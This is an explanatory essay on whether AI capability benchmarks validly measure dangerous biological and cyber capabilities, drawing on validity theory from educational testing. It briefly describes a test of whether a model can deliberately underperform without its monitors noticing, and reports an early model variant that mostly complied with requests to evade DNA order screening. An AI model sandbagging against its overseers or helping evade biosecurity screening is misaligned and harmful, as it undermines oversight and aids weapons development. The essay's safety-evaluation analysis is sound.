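# Using AI capability benchmarks as evidence of dangerous capabilities

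## How research benchmarks came to inform safety decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Researchers build most benchmarks to track progress in their field. They give a new model the same questions as the last one, and the change in score is a rough measure of improvement. In recent years, companies and governments have also cited these scores as evidence on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The answer affects which safeguards the model gets and whether the public can use it.

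FutureHouse, a research organisation that works on AI for science, originally built ProtocolQA to test whether AI systems could be useful to biologists. It took common published laboratory protocols (the written instructions for experiments) and introduced serious errors into them. Each question describes the result a scientist would get by following the flawed protocol, and the model has to find the fix. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a ProtocolQA score as part of its evidence on biological and chemical threats. The system card is the safety report released with the company's most capable public model to date.

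OpenAI had given the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. It set its threshold at 54%, the 80th percentile of their scores. Astra scored 41.36%. Because the model declines some questions about risky biology, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success. That score was 45.37%, which is also below the threshold.

Astra passed three other tests. It scored 55.78% on a set of virology questions, where OpenAI's threshold was 31%. The other two tested practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and Astra passed one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI thought that two of the three tests might have become too easy to be informative, and was considering dropping them. It still concluded that it should treat Astra as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but said that laboratory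 studies might change that conclusion.

### The policies behind the scores

"High" is a term from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a frontier safety framework, a company's written policy linking test results to safeguards. The company names the abilities it is worried about, describes levels of each, and says what protections a model needs once it reaches a level. In biology, OpenAI uses High for a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The next level, Critical, is for a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

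*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that the comparable levels at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also concern help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific education. Such documents have become common, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of their provisions remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including the European Union, have begun to write some of them into law.

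The frameworks are meant to catch dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could substantially help cause large-scale harm. An impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this standard, the same good answer about a failed experiment can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another, depending on the training, equipment and materials each already has.

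The direct way to test for a dangerous capability is to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. That requires human participants and, for biology, ideally a laboratory, and few developers have the time and money to repeat it for every release. A benchmark takes far less of both, but its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. For Astra, OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). It still describes its results as a lower bound, since more effort or further training might improve performance.

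Someone then has to set a threshold, the score or finding at which a decision changes. OpenAI calls its 54% threshold on ProtocolQA "indicative", which is fair, because the company judged Astra's level by considering four results together.

### Five benchmarks and what their builders wanted

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues released in 2024. *LABBench2* (2026), the paper on its successor, describes the original as the first benchmark for AI systems doing practical biological research, with tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures, troubleshooting protocols and using databases. The new version has more than 1,900 tasks and, like the original, is meant to measure how well AI can assist with research. Ho and Berg note that LAB-Bench's builders did not design it to measure risky biology.

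GPQA is even less closely related to weapons. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof", and it became a standard test of scientific reasoning. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got only 34% right, despite spending more than half an hour on average with full access to the web. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. Rein and colleagues built GPQA for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. But Anthropic and OpenAI both used it to assess biological capabilities, according to *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer.

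SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot complex virology experiments, including the parts that depend on unwritten know-how. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and the model must select all the true statements, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Astra scored 55.78% on this test. However, VCT scores do not always come from the same questions. OpenAI ran 322 questions on Astra, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full set at 279 and uses only the 107 that need no image.

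The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a mixed case because it was designed both to measure hazardous knowledge and to help researchers develop unlearning, a way of altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, developed by a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Experts first worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions about knowledge the attacker would need.

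The second purpose affected the questions. Because the builders were publishing the test, they removed sensitive material and asked about facts close to the hazardous knowledge, on the theory that a method that erases those facts will also erase much of the hazardous knowledge. This is a sensible design for testing unlearning but less clearly one for detecting weapons expertise, and Ho and Berg suspect it explains why many WMDP questions read to them like a science quiz. The benchmark has since gained a third use. For Astra, OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions to test whether the model could deliberately score badly without its monitors noticing.

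*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, also had two audiences. It collects 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to recover a secret string. The AI system gets the files and a command line and has to do the same. The first human team to solve each task took anywhere from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The paper's stated aims were to help policymakers and developers reduce cyber risk and to explore the use of AI in penetration testing, where defenders attack their own systems to find vulnerabilities. These aims are hard to separate because the attacker and the tester do much the same work.

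### How far developers rely on them

Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models. The argument was that if a model could not do well on a biology quiz, it was hard to see how it could help anyone build a weapon. Almost any reasonably hard biology test would do for this, whatever its original purpose, and research benchmarks were already available. Ho and Berg suggest that these benchmarks became popular partly because they were convenient and partly because public benchmarks let outsiders compare different companies' models. Companies described most of their other tests in too little detail for outsiders to interpret the results.

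In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed the published safety reports of eight developers. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions with automatic grading, made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. The percentages rest on few evaluations, with ten at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, each for a single release. Ho and Berg also counted four LAB-Bench subtests at Anthropic as one evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share from 40% to 54%. Still, benchmarks were a large part of the biological risk evaluations these three companies published. Meta said it had run tests but gave almost no detail. For xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether those companies had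 run any.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was one such model. The testing included benchmarks and other methods, such as red teaming, in which experts try by hand to get dangerous help from a model. The decisions therefore rested only partly on benchmark scores, and the published reports seldom make clear how much the scores mattered.

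By late 2026 developers had tied benchmark scores more closely to their policies. Ho and Berg had found no clear threshold for any individual test at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, but OpenAI now publishes such thresholds. Tests borrowed from research also remain in use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) has one group of evaluations for beneficial capabilities, such as medicinal chemistry, and another, called Preparedness, for dangerous ones. The second group includes ProtocolQA, which FutureHouse built to see whether AI could help biologists.

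Companies sometimes acknowledge that a benchmark is only loosely connected to the danger it is used to assess. OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, on general biochemistry questions and explained that the abilities they test are correlated with biological risk but do not contribute directly to it. The company would investigate further if the score rose 30% over the previous model's, and it rose 1.35 percentage points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly treats VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

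OpenAI has meanwhile added newer tests to its older ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI reported in November, including one in which the model had to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without help. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying. In cybersecurity, OpenAI kept its own set of capture-the-flag challenges for GPT-5.5 and, to rule out the Critical level, added tests of whether the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software.

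SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, gives some idea of what a benchmark score now contributes. SecureBio, which built VCT, ran it on OpenAI's next flagship model before release, alongside multi-step tasks, refusal tests and conversations with virologists. The model scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts. The most consequential finding came from the refusal tests. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The VCT score had only confirmed that the model knew a great deal of virology, which nobody doubted.

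When developers rely on a benchmark, they infer a capability from a score, and then a danger from the capability. For example, OpenAI observed that Astra scored 41% on 108 ProtocolQA questions about protocols with planted errors. From this score, OpenAI infers how well Astra can troubleshoot experiments, including unpublished ones and those with mistakes that nobody planted. It then infers whether a novice with that kind of help could come meaningfully closer to making a weapon. This second inference rests on OpenAI's hypothesis that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially unwritten know-how and troubleshooting. Either inference could be wrong. A model might do well on the questions but be little use at a laboratory bench, or it might be an excellent troubleshooter but leave the novice stuck for lack of materials, equipment or practical skill.

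## What validity means, and whether it includes the consequences of using a test

People who design school exams and job tests have argued for about a century over how to check inferences like the ones OpenAI draws from ProtocolQA. They call what they are checking "validity". Most specialists think the word should describe an interpretation of a test score, rather than the test itself as in ordinary speech, because a score means nothing until somebody interprets it, and people can interpret the same score in several ways.

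Specialists validate an interpretation of test scores rather than the test itself, because the same score can be used to support different claims. A college might read a high mark on a mathematics exam as a sign that the student will cope with a degree. A school might read it as proof that the student has mastered the syllabus, or as a reason to choose one class over another next year. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, since a student who knows the syllabus perfectly can still struggle at college.

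Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015) lists this as a point of wide agreement among theorists who disagree about much else. Most also accept that validity is a matter of degree and that checking it is never finished. Someone has to review the old evidence when new kinds of people take a test or the theory behind it changes. Every new AI model is a new kind of test-taker, so each one calls for such a review.

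### From prediction to meaning

Lauwaert (2023) dates the start of validation to the beginning of the twentieth century, after Karl Pearson invented the correlation coefficient in 1896. This number, between −1 and 1, shows how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Testers could now easily check their work by comparing applicants' scores with how the same people later did at college or in a job, an outcome they called the criterion. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is "valid for anything with which it correlates".

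Edward Cureton gave a more careful account in 1951, in the first edition of *Educational Measurement*, the field's main handbook. He wrote that the essential question is "how well a test does the job it is employed to do", and that the same test may do one job well and another badly. He measured this by the correlation between the scores and the true criterion. Nobody observes the true criterion, because college grades and supervisors' ratings contain errors, so the standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that isn't random error. If scores correlate 0.40 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64, the estimated correlation with true job performance is 0.40 divided by 0.80, or 0.50.

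All of this depends on having a criterion to check the test against, and often there isn't one. For example, there is no record of how anxious people truly are to compare with their scores on an anxiety test. For AI and biological weapons, the criterion is clear enough (whether a novice with the model could make such a weapon), but nobody can run that experiment.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way around the problem in 1955. They used the word construct for an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Establishing construct validity is slow and much like other scientific research. A tester sets out a theory of how the construct relates to other things and then checks its predictions. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before surgery and fall after successful treatment. They should also correlate with other measures of anxiety, and only weakly with vocabulary. If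 a prediction fails, the test or the theory is flawed, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, spent much of his career widening this idea. Many testers before him had worked with separate kinds of validity, such as whether a school exam matched the syllabus or whether a job test predicted performance. In the 1989 edition of the handbook, Messick argued that all such findings are evidence about one thing, what the scores mean. He also named two ways a test can mislead. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as when a reading test omits comprehension. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores partly reflect something else, such as how well a child taking a reading test handles a computer.

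Messick's definition of validity covered "inferences and actions based on test scores", and the field has argued about the word "actions" ever since. Including actions meant that a tester had to defend what people did with a score as well as what they took it to mean. Messick set this out in a table with columns for interpretation and use and rows for evidence and consequences, where the social effects of testing had their own cell.

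The nearest thing to an official definition of validity is in the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish together. It defines validity as how well theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores, given what someone proposes to use the test for. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, calls this the consensus definition because a joint committee arrived at it after two rounds of comment from dozens of professional bodies and testing companies. She argues that anyone who departs from it should say so and explain why, though she doesn't think a committee's approval makes a definition correct.

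### Kane's interpretation/use argument

Messick's account was thorough but very hard to apply, because testers had no obvious place to start or stop. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers a more practical procedure. The tester first writes down every inference and assumption between a person's answers and the final conclusion or decision, which together form the interpretation/use argument. The tester then checks whether the argument is coherent and complete, and whether each inference and assumption is plausible.

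Kane usually lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A driving test shows how they differ. A candidate drives around a town for forty minutes while an examiner in the passenger seat records faults.

Scoring is the inference from what the candidate did to a mark. For example, the candidate rolls through a stop sign and the examiner records a serious fault. This inference depends on examiners noticing the same things and applying the same rules, so it fails if one of them was looking at the clipboard or is harder on teenagers. The licensing authority could check this by having two examiners mark the same drive independently.

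Generalisation is the inference from the mark on this drive to the candidate's average mark over many similar drives, with other examiners, routes and days. It could fail if, for example, this route had no roundabouts and the candidate can't handle them. Retesting some candidates would show how much marks vary, and a longer test would reduce that variation. The conclusion is still only about the candidate's expected score on similar driving tests.

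Extrapolation is the step from performance on the test to driving outside it. The authority wants to know how the candidate will drive alone, at night, in the rain or with friends in the back seat. Having an examiner in the car probably changes how people drive, and repeating the test with an examiner won't show by how much. Crash records are the obvious evidence, but people who failed aren't on the road. The authority can therefore compare drivers who passed well with those who passed narrowly, but can't easily tell how the people who failed would have driven.

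Even if the authority could predict every candidate's crash risk perfectly, it would still have to decide how much risk to accept. A stricter pass mark might save lives, but it might also make people lose their jobs or lead some of them to drive without a licence. To defend the pass mark, the authority needs evidence about what happens when it acts on the scores, and a view about which outcomes matter most.

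Testers sometimes lay out each inference in a form devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, with a datum (the starting fact), a claim, and a warrant that connects them. *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) does this for an assessment of students training as exercise physiologists. For extrapolation in the driving test, the datum is a high expected score, the claim is that the candidate will drive safely alone, and the warrant is that people who drive well beside an examiner generally drive well without one. Crash statistics could serve as backing for the warrant. A rebuttal would describe an exception, such as a candidate who drives well only when someone is watching. Each claim becomes the datum for the next inference, so a gap in one inference undermines all the later ones.

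The four inferences aren't compulsory. Raymond and colleagues quote Kane's remark that he intended them "as examples and not as a checklist", and complain that researchers in medical education often copy the list without asking whether it suits their test. Others skip the argument and report whatever evidence they have. Researchers who build language tests have added a first step, establishing what activities the test should cover, and another before extrapolation, asking whether the intended skill explains the scores. They also split the last inference in two, asking separately whether the scores can support a decision, such as a pass or a fail, and whether using the test benefits people. They did this because researchers kept confusing the two questions, and because nobody can establish the benefits until the test is in use.

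Terminology varies too. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, calls the last inference "implications". But the guides agree that every step from a performance to a decision is an assumption that might be unjustified. *Validation of educational assessments* follows a score through these steps, from an observed performance, such as a multiple-choice answer or an interview with a patient, to a decision about the person.

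Using ProtocolQA involves all four inferences. The scoring inference requires choosing whether to count refusals as successes. Generalisation depends on 108 questions. If they were a random sample of all the questions one could write about flawed protocols, the margin of error would be up to about nine percentage points either way, enough for the higher of Astra's two scores to reach OpenAI's threshold. Extrapolation goes from performance on the questions to performance in real laboratory work. The decision is whether to apply the safeguards for High capability. Adding questions would narrow the margin of error, but it would not show how well the scores predict performance in the laboratory.

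### The case for counting consequences

Kane's chain ends in a decision, so anyone who validates the whole chain has to examine the effects of that decision. Messick and Shepard agree that the effects of using a test are part of the evidence for that use. Their argument starts from Cureton's point, which almost nobody disputes, that a test can suit one purpose and not another. Shepard adds that the purpose usually includes a promise that giving the test will do some good, which has to be supported by evidence about the test's effects.

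One of Kane's examples, which Shepard retells, shows how many assumptions a simple use of a test can involve. A college gives new students an algebra test, then sends high scorers straight to calculus and low scorers to a remedial course. The college is assuming that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra, that the remedial course teaches it, and that high scorers wouldn't do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too. If they would, the scores don't justify treating the two groups differently, however well the test measures algebra. To find out, the college has to look at what happens to students after it places them.

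Shepard extends the argument to unwanted effects. A college that counts the benefits it hoped for should also count the harm. Looking for every possible effect could be endless, but Shepard thinks testers can narrow the search by using what they know about similar tests. For example, research on high-stakes school exams has found that teachers shift lesson time to the tested subjects and drill pupils in the test's format, which inflates scores. Anyone who promotes a new school test by promising better learning should therefore check for learning with some other measure.

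Shepard also limits what counts as a validity problem. She writes that a test's validity does not depend on its price or on whether a school can afford the computers to run it. But it is a validity problem if pupils do badly because they have never used the software.

Messick instead distinguished a test's bad effects by their cause, which people who cite him on social consequences often miss. An employer might find that a test screens out more applicants from one group than another. If the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that needs very little, the scores reflect something irrelevant, and the employer's interpretation of them is invalid. If the difference reflects skills that the job requires, the interpretation can still be valid. The effect still matters, but Messick counted it towards the test's "functional worth", meaning how far testing achieves its goals without unintended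 harm. He treated this as one aspect of validating the use. The *Standards* take much the same position on interpretation, and leave harm that doesn't come from a measurement fault to those who decide whether to use the test.

### The case for keeping them separate

In the title of a 1997 article, James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, called "consequential validity" the right concern but the wrong concept. He wanted test makers and users to investigate the effects of testing, but he thought that including those effects in the definition of validity would only confuse people, who needed a clear idea of whether the conclusions they drew from scores were accurate. William Mehrens made the same point that year with a medical example, which Cizek quotes. When a man has a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, whether the reading is an accurate sign of cancer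 is a separate question from what his treatment will do to him.

Shepard's best reply is that Popham has the public's understanding of validity backwards. She argues that when testing specialists tell a court or a parent that a test is valid, the listener takes them to mean that it is fit for its purpose, so retreating to a narrow technical meaning afterwards would be a "bait-and-switch". Some of her evidence for this is thin. She counts visits to a Wikipedia page and Google search results, which show that many people look the word up but not what they believe it means. The legal history is better evidence. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that had used intelligence tests to choose staff for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded black employees, and the company had no evidence that they related to job performance. The court held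 that any test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". This supports Shepard's view that a claim of validity has to refer to a use. It gives less support to including every consequence, because the court might have allowed the tests if the company had shown a link to job performance, even though they excluded the same people.

Cizek makes the most developed case for separating validity from the consequences of using a test. He distinguishes what a test's scores mean from whether they should be used for a particular purpose. His example is a biology exam that a state might require for a high school diploma. A close match between the exam and the biology syllabus is evidence that the scores reflect knowledge of biology, but not that the state should refuse diplomas to people who fail. If the requirement also persuaded more students to stay in school, that would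 count in its favour, but it would not show that the exam measures biology.

Cizek concludes that evidence about what scores mean and evidence for using a test cannot compensate for each other, so they cannot be combined into the single "integrated evaluative judgment" that Messick called validity. Cizek says nobody has ever produced such a judgment. He would keep the word "validity" for the meaning of scores and call the defence of a test's use "justification".

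He does allow that, in rare cases, consequences can reveal what a test measures. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. When the line was very close to the workers, the men did worse because their longer arms left them cramped. Their failure rate showed that the test of packing speed was partly a test of arm length. Messick would have said the same, and the two hardly disagree about harm that comes from a fault in measurement.

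Shepard disputes that anyone can settle the meaning of scores before knowing their use. Cizek lists a match with the curriculum as evidence about meaning, but when a school district is replacing its curriculum, which one the test should match depends on the use. The district needs a test of the new material to measure progress towards the new standards, but it should test the old material, which it actually taught, to decide who graduates. Cizek's framework allows an answer, because testers must state each intended interpretation precisely and validate it separately. "Knows the old curriculum" and "knows the new curriculum" are different interpretations, and researchers can check either one without knowing how the district will use the scores. Still, the district would never have thought to distinguish them without the uses in mind.

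Shepard thinks Cizek should look for the missing integrated judgments in programmes of research rather than in a single publication. She points to long investigations of the SAT in college admissions, and of a readiness test that schools used to keep low-scoring children out of kindergarten. She concedes that complete examples are scarce.

Cizek is right that strong evidence about what scores mean can't justify a bad use, but that doesn't rule out using one word for both. Kane's chain combines separate requirements in a single judgement, since every inference has to hold and a strong one can't make up for a weak one. Cizek's practical argument is stronger. Testers have spent decades refining their methods for studying what scores mean, but have no comparable methods for deciding whether to use them. As a result, he says, whoever is loudest or best funded often decides. He suggests borrowing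 from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work. Justifying a use would then mean examining its consequences (including how often it wrongly passes or fails people), its costs, its fairness and the alternatives to testing.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity much more narrowly in *The Concept of Validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and mercury expands as it warms. The thermometer would be just as valid if nobody had ever checked it, or if everyone who read it made foolish decisions. On this view, validity is a property of the test, and validation is finding out whether the test has it.

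Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary, because older children tend to be taller and know more words. By Guilford's rule, a tape measure would be a valid vocabulary test. The causal condition of Borsboom and colleagues rules this out, since knowing more words doesn't make a child taller. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what validity means from how anyone can know that a test has it. They treat when and how to use scores as a separate, ethical question.

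Shepard objects that scores usually have several causes. If an intelligence test responds both to intelligence and to practice on similar questions, intelligence causes some of the variation, so the test seems to be valid under the definition. Borsboom and colleagues openly accept that a test can be valid in their sense and still be unreliable, biased or bad at predicting anything. Their best defence is that bias and unreliability already have names, and that if "invalid" covered every possible fault, calling a test invalid wouldn't show anyone what to fix. But a school official who heard that a test was valid, and later learned that it was biased, would have good reason to feel misled.

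### An accurate test that does harm

The positions are easiest to compare on a test that measures accurately but still harms people. Shepard discusses a close case. In 1972, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California issued an injunction against using IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", as schools then called them. The school district claimed that these children, who had scored below 75, could not benefit from ordinary lessons and would be better off in the special classes. The court accepted that children placed there by mistake suffered lasting injury. The classes taught social skills and grooming instead of academic subjects, and other pupils ridiculed the children in them.

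The plaintiffs also argued that the tests were racially biased, and the court was persuaded. To set that issue aside, suppose the tests were unbiased and measured every child's current cognitive functioning without error, but the special classes were just as bad.

Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the test valid, because the attribute exists and causes the scores. Cizek would say that the district interpreted the scores correctly but was not justified in how it used them. Popham could agree with Cizek, and might add that the district should have studied the effects of its policy. In Kane's terms, the scoring and generalisation steps hold, but the argument fails when the district concludes that a low-scoring child belongs in the special class.

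Shepard concludes that the test was not valid for this purpose, because the district had claimed that the scores would match children with suitable teaching and they didn't. A National Research Council panel on special education, with Messick among its leaders, likewise held in 1982 that no measure could be valid for placing children if the placements did the children no good. The case fits Messick's own theory less easily. The harm doesn't come from any fault in measurement, so under his theory the scores can still be interpreted as measures of cognitive functioning, and the failure is one of functional worth.

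Nobody in this debate would let the district carry on, but they describe its mistake differently, and the district could exploit a weakness in each description. Under a narrow definition, it could call the test valid and hope that parents took this as approval of the policy. Under Shepard's, it could try to keep the word "valid" by claiming only that the scores predict who will struggle in ordinary classes, which may be true, and not that the special classes help. Shepard can answer that placing students in those classes is a use of the scores whatever the district says, and that unintended effects count. But this answer requires a judgement about how much harm is too much, and Cizek would ask why a testing specialist should make it.

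In 2022, people still disagreed about whether validity includes the consequences of using a test. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) comes from a public discussion between Cizek and the two people then writing the validity chapter for the next edition of *Educational Measurement*. One of the two acknowledged long-standing disagreements with Cizek, particularly over consequences.

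Both sides agree that the use of a test needs defending. Cizek calls validity necessary but not sufficient for using a test, and he wants guidelines for justifying uses that are as rigorous as those for interpreting scores. He also quotes Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who wrote in 2007 that validity can play an important part in decisions about selecting people or changing society but "cannot by itself justify them". Shepard, Kane and Messick demand the same evidence but treat it as part of validity. Under the *Standards*, whoever proposes a new use must justify it. So even if FutureHouse proved that ProtocolQA measures skill at troubleshooting experiments, OpenAI would still have to explain why a score of 54% should change how it protects a model.

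## What changes when a test is put to a new use

OpenAI uses ProtocolQA to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing specialists call this repurposing, which *What Does It Mean to Repurpose a Test?* (Wendler and Powers, 2009) describes as using a test with people, or for purposes, that its designers did not have in mind.

Both changes can happen to the same test. *A Validity Framework for the Use and Development of Exported Assessments* (Oliveri, Lawless and Young, 2015) describes the EXADEP, a Spanish-language test for postgraduate admissions that dates from 1968. Its developers meant it for universities in Puerto Rico, but universities in Spain and Central and South America now use it too, so it has new test takers. Some institutions also use it to award scholarships, which is a new purpose. Similarly, OpenAI uses ProtocolQA for a new purpose and runs it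 on models that did not exist when FutureHouse wrote the questions.

According to Oliveri and colleagues, Wendler and Powers say that before anyone relies on a repurposed test, there should be a plausible argument that it should work in its new role, and then evidence that it does. The *Standards* make whoever proposes a new use responsible for justifying it, so OpenAI is responsible for both and may have to collect the new evidence itself. FutureHouse, as the test's developer, has the smaller duty of warning users about misuses it can foresee.

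Some of the old evidence may still apply to OpenAI's use of ProtocolQA, but OpenAI also changed the test. FutureHouse released it as multiple choice, and *LABBench2* notes that OpenAI made its own version in which the model has to write an answer. Recognising the right fix in a list is easier than thinking of it, so evidence about the first version may not hold for the second.

### Checking a new population

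When a new group's average score on a test differs from the original group's, the test may still work the same way for both, since one group may know more. Testing organisations therefore compare people from the two groups who have the same total score. If one group still does much better on a particular question, that question shows differential item functioning, and something other than the tested skill is probably affecting the answers. For example, a maths question about cricket might be harder for American students than for Indian students who are equally good at maths.

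Kim and Chung (2019), in *Psychometric Evidence to Assess Expanded Test Use*, tried this on a language exam that 132,486 people had taken in a single administration. They split the test takers by nationality or region, treating one group as the original population and the other as newcomers. On the first section, the newcomers averaged about 79 out of 100 and the original group 65. Among people matched by total score, about two thirds of the questions showed little or no difference between the groups, but about a fifth showed a large one. Most of the questions with a large difference favoured the newcomers, while most with a moderate difference favoured the original group, so the effects may partly cancel out in the total score.

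Kim and Chung point out that subject experts often cannot explain why a question behaves differently for two groups. The method flags questions for review but does not show whether the test is fair, so they also compared total scores. They worked out the conversion from raw marks to reported scores separately for each group, using that group's answers, then checked whether the two conversions agreed.

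This analysis needs many test takers in each group, but for ProtocolQA OpenAI had 19 scientists and one new model. It also matches test takers on their total scores, so it can only find questions that are unusually easy or hard compared with the rest of the test. That limitation could matter a great deal for AI, because if a model had seen all the original protocols in training, every question might be easier for it and the analysis would not single out any of them.

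### A licensing exam that became a ranking

Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination was put to a new use while its test takers stayed the same. It is a multiple-choice exam on the science behind medicine, which students usually take about halfway through medical school. State medical boards use it, along with later exams, to decide who may practise. The boards only need to know whether a candidate passed, but for decades candidates also received a three-digit score. Directors of residency programmes, in which new doctors train in a specialty, began using this score to choose between applicants. They had more applications than they could read closely, and the score let them compare students from different medical schools.

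McGaghie, Cohen and Wayne examined this practice in their 2011 paper, *Are United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1 and 2 Scores Valid Measures for Postgraduate Medical Residency Selection Decisions?* They combined nine studies covering 393 medical students, residents and fellows in total. Researchers had measured the participants' clinical skills reliably, for instance by watching them insert a central venous line. Neither Step 1 nor Step 2 scores correlated with these skills. They concluded that, in Kane's terms, the argument for choosing residents by score failed at extrapolation and at decision.

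That result may somewhat understate how well the scores predict performance. Everyone in the nine studies had already got into medical school, and correlations shrink when a study includes only people who have done fairly well. Scores also predict some things better than others. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 80 studies, *Associations between residency selection strategies and doctor performance*, Kenny, McInnes and Singh found the strongest links between exams such as Step 1 and later exams. Interviews and reference letters predicted little or nothing. A programme therefore had some reason to look at Step 1 scores if it worried about its residents failing their specialty exams, but much less if it wanted people who were good at procedures.

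In February 2020 the bodies that run the exam announced that they would report Step 1 only as pass or fail, and they made the change in January 2022. Programme directors still had too many applicants, and many turned to the score from Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a later exam. They were still using a licensing exam to rank people, though Step 2 was arguably a better choice because it is closer to patient care. A 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues had also found that hospital patients treated by doctors trained abroad were less likely to die if their doctor had scored higher on Step 2.

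Step 1 pass rates also fell, from about 96% in 2021 to about 92% in 2023 among first-time candidates from American and Canadian MD schools. Students may have studied less once a high score no longer helped them, but the examiners raised the pass mark slightly at the same time, so it's hard to know how much of the fall was due to the new score reporting.

### From comparing models to judging one

Residency programmes used a test with a pass mark to rank people. AI developers have done the reverse, taking benchmarks that rank models and using them to judge one model against a fixed level.

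The absolute difficulty of a benchmark hardly matters for ranking models, as long as better models score higher. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, covers similar skills, but models have to write their own answers and often have to find the information in a file or database. *LABBench2* reports that accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the first version, depending on the model and the type of task. The lower scores leave room to track progress. But the models were equally capable on both tests, so a safety threshold set at a given score on one version would correspond to a quite different level of capability on the other.

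Ranking models and assessing their safety also require different questions. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank them, so a benchmark builder has good reason to drop it. But it could be the most important question in a safety assessment. For example, if every model can explain the step at which novices usually fail, a company would want to know that.

Researchers usually report average performance because they want to know how a model typically does, but someone trying to misuse a model can run it many times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in five, and each attempt is independent, a person who makes ten attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success.

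The person also has to recognise the success. This is easy if the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests. It is much harder if the model has given a novice ten explanations for a failed experiment, because the novice may have to try them one by one in the laboratory. For ProtocolQA, average accuracy may be a reasonable guide to how much the model would help a novice, but it probably understates the help to an experienced biologist, who can discard the bad suggestions. The new version, ProtocolQA2, requires the model to name only one important error, since models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. This makes the answers easier to mark, but a real user could ask for the whole list.

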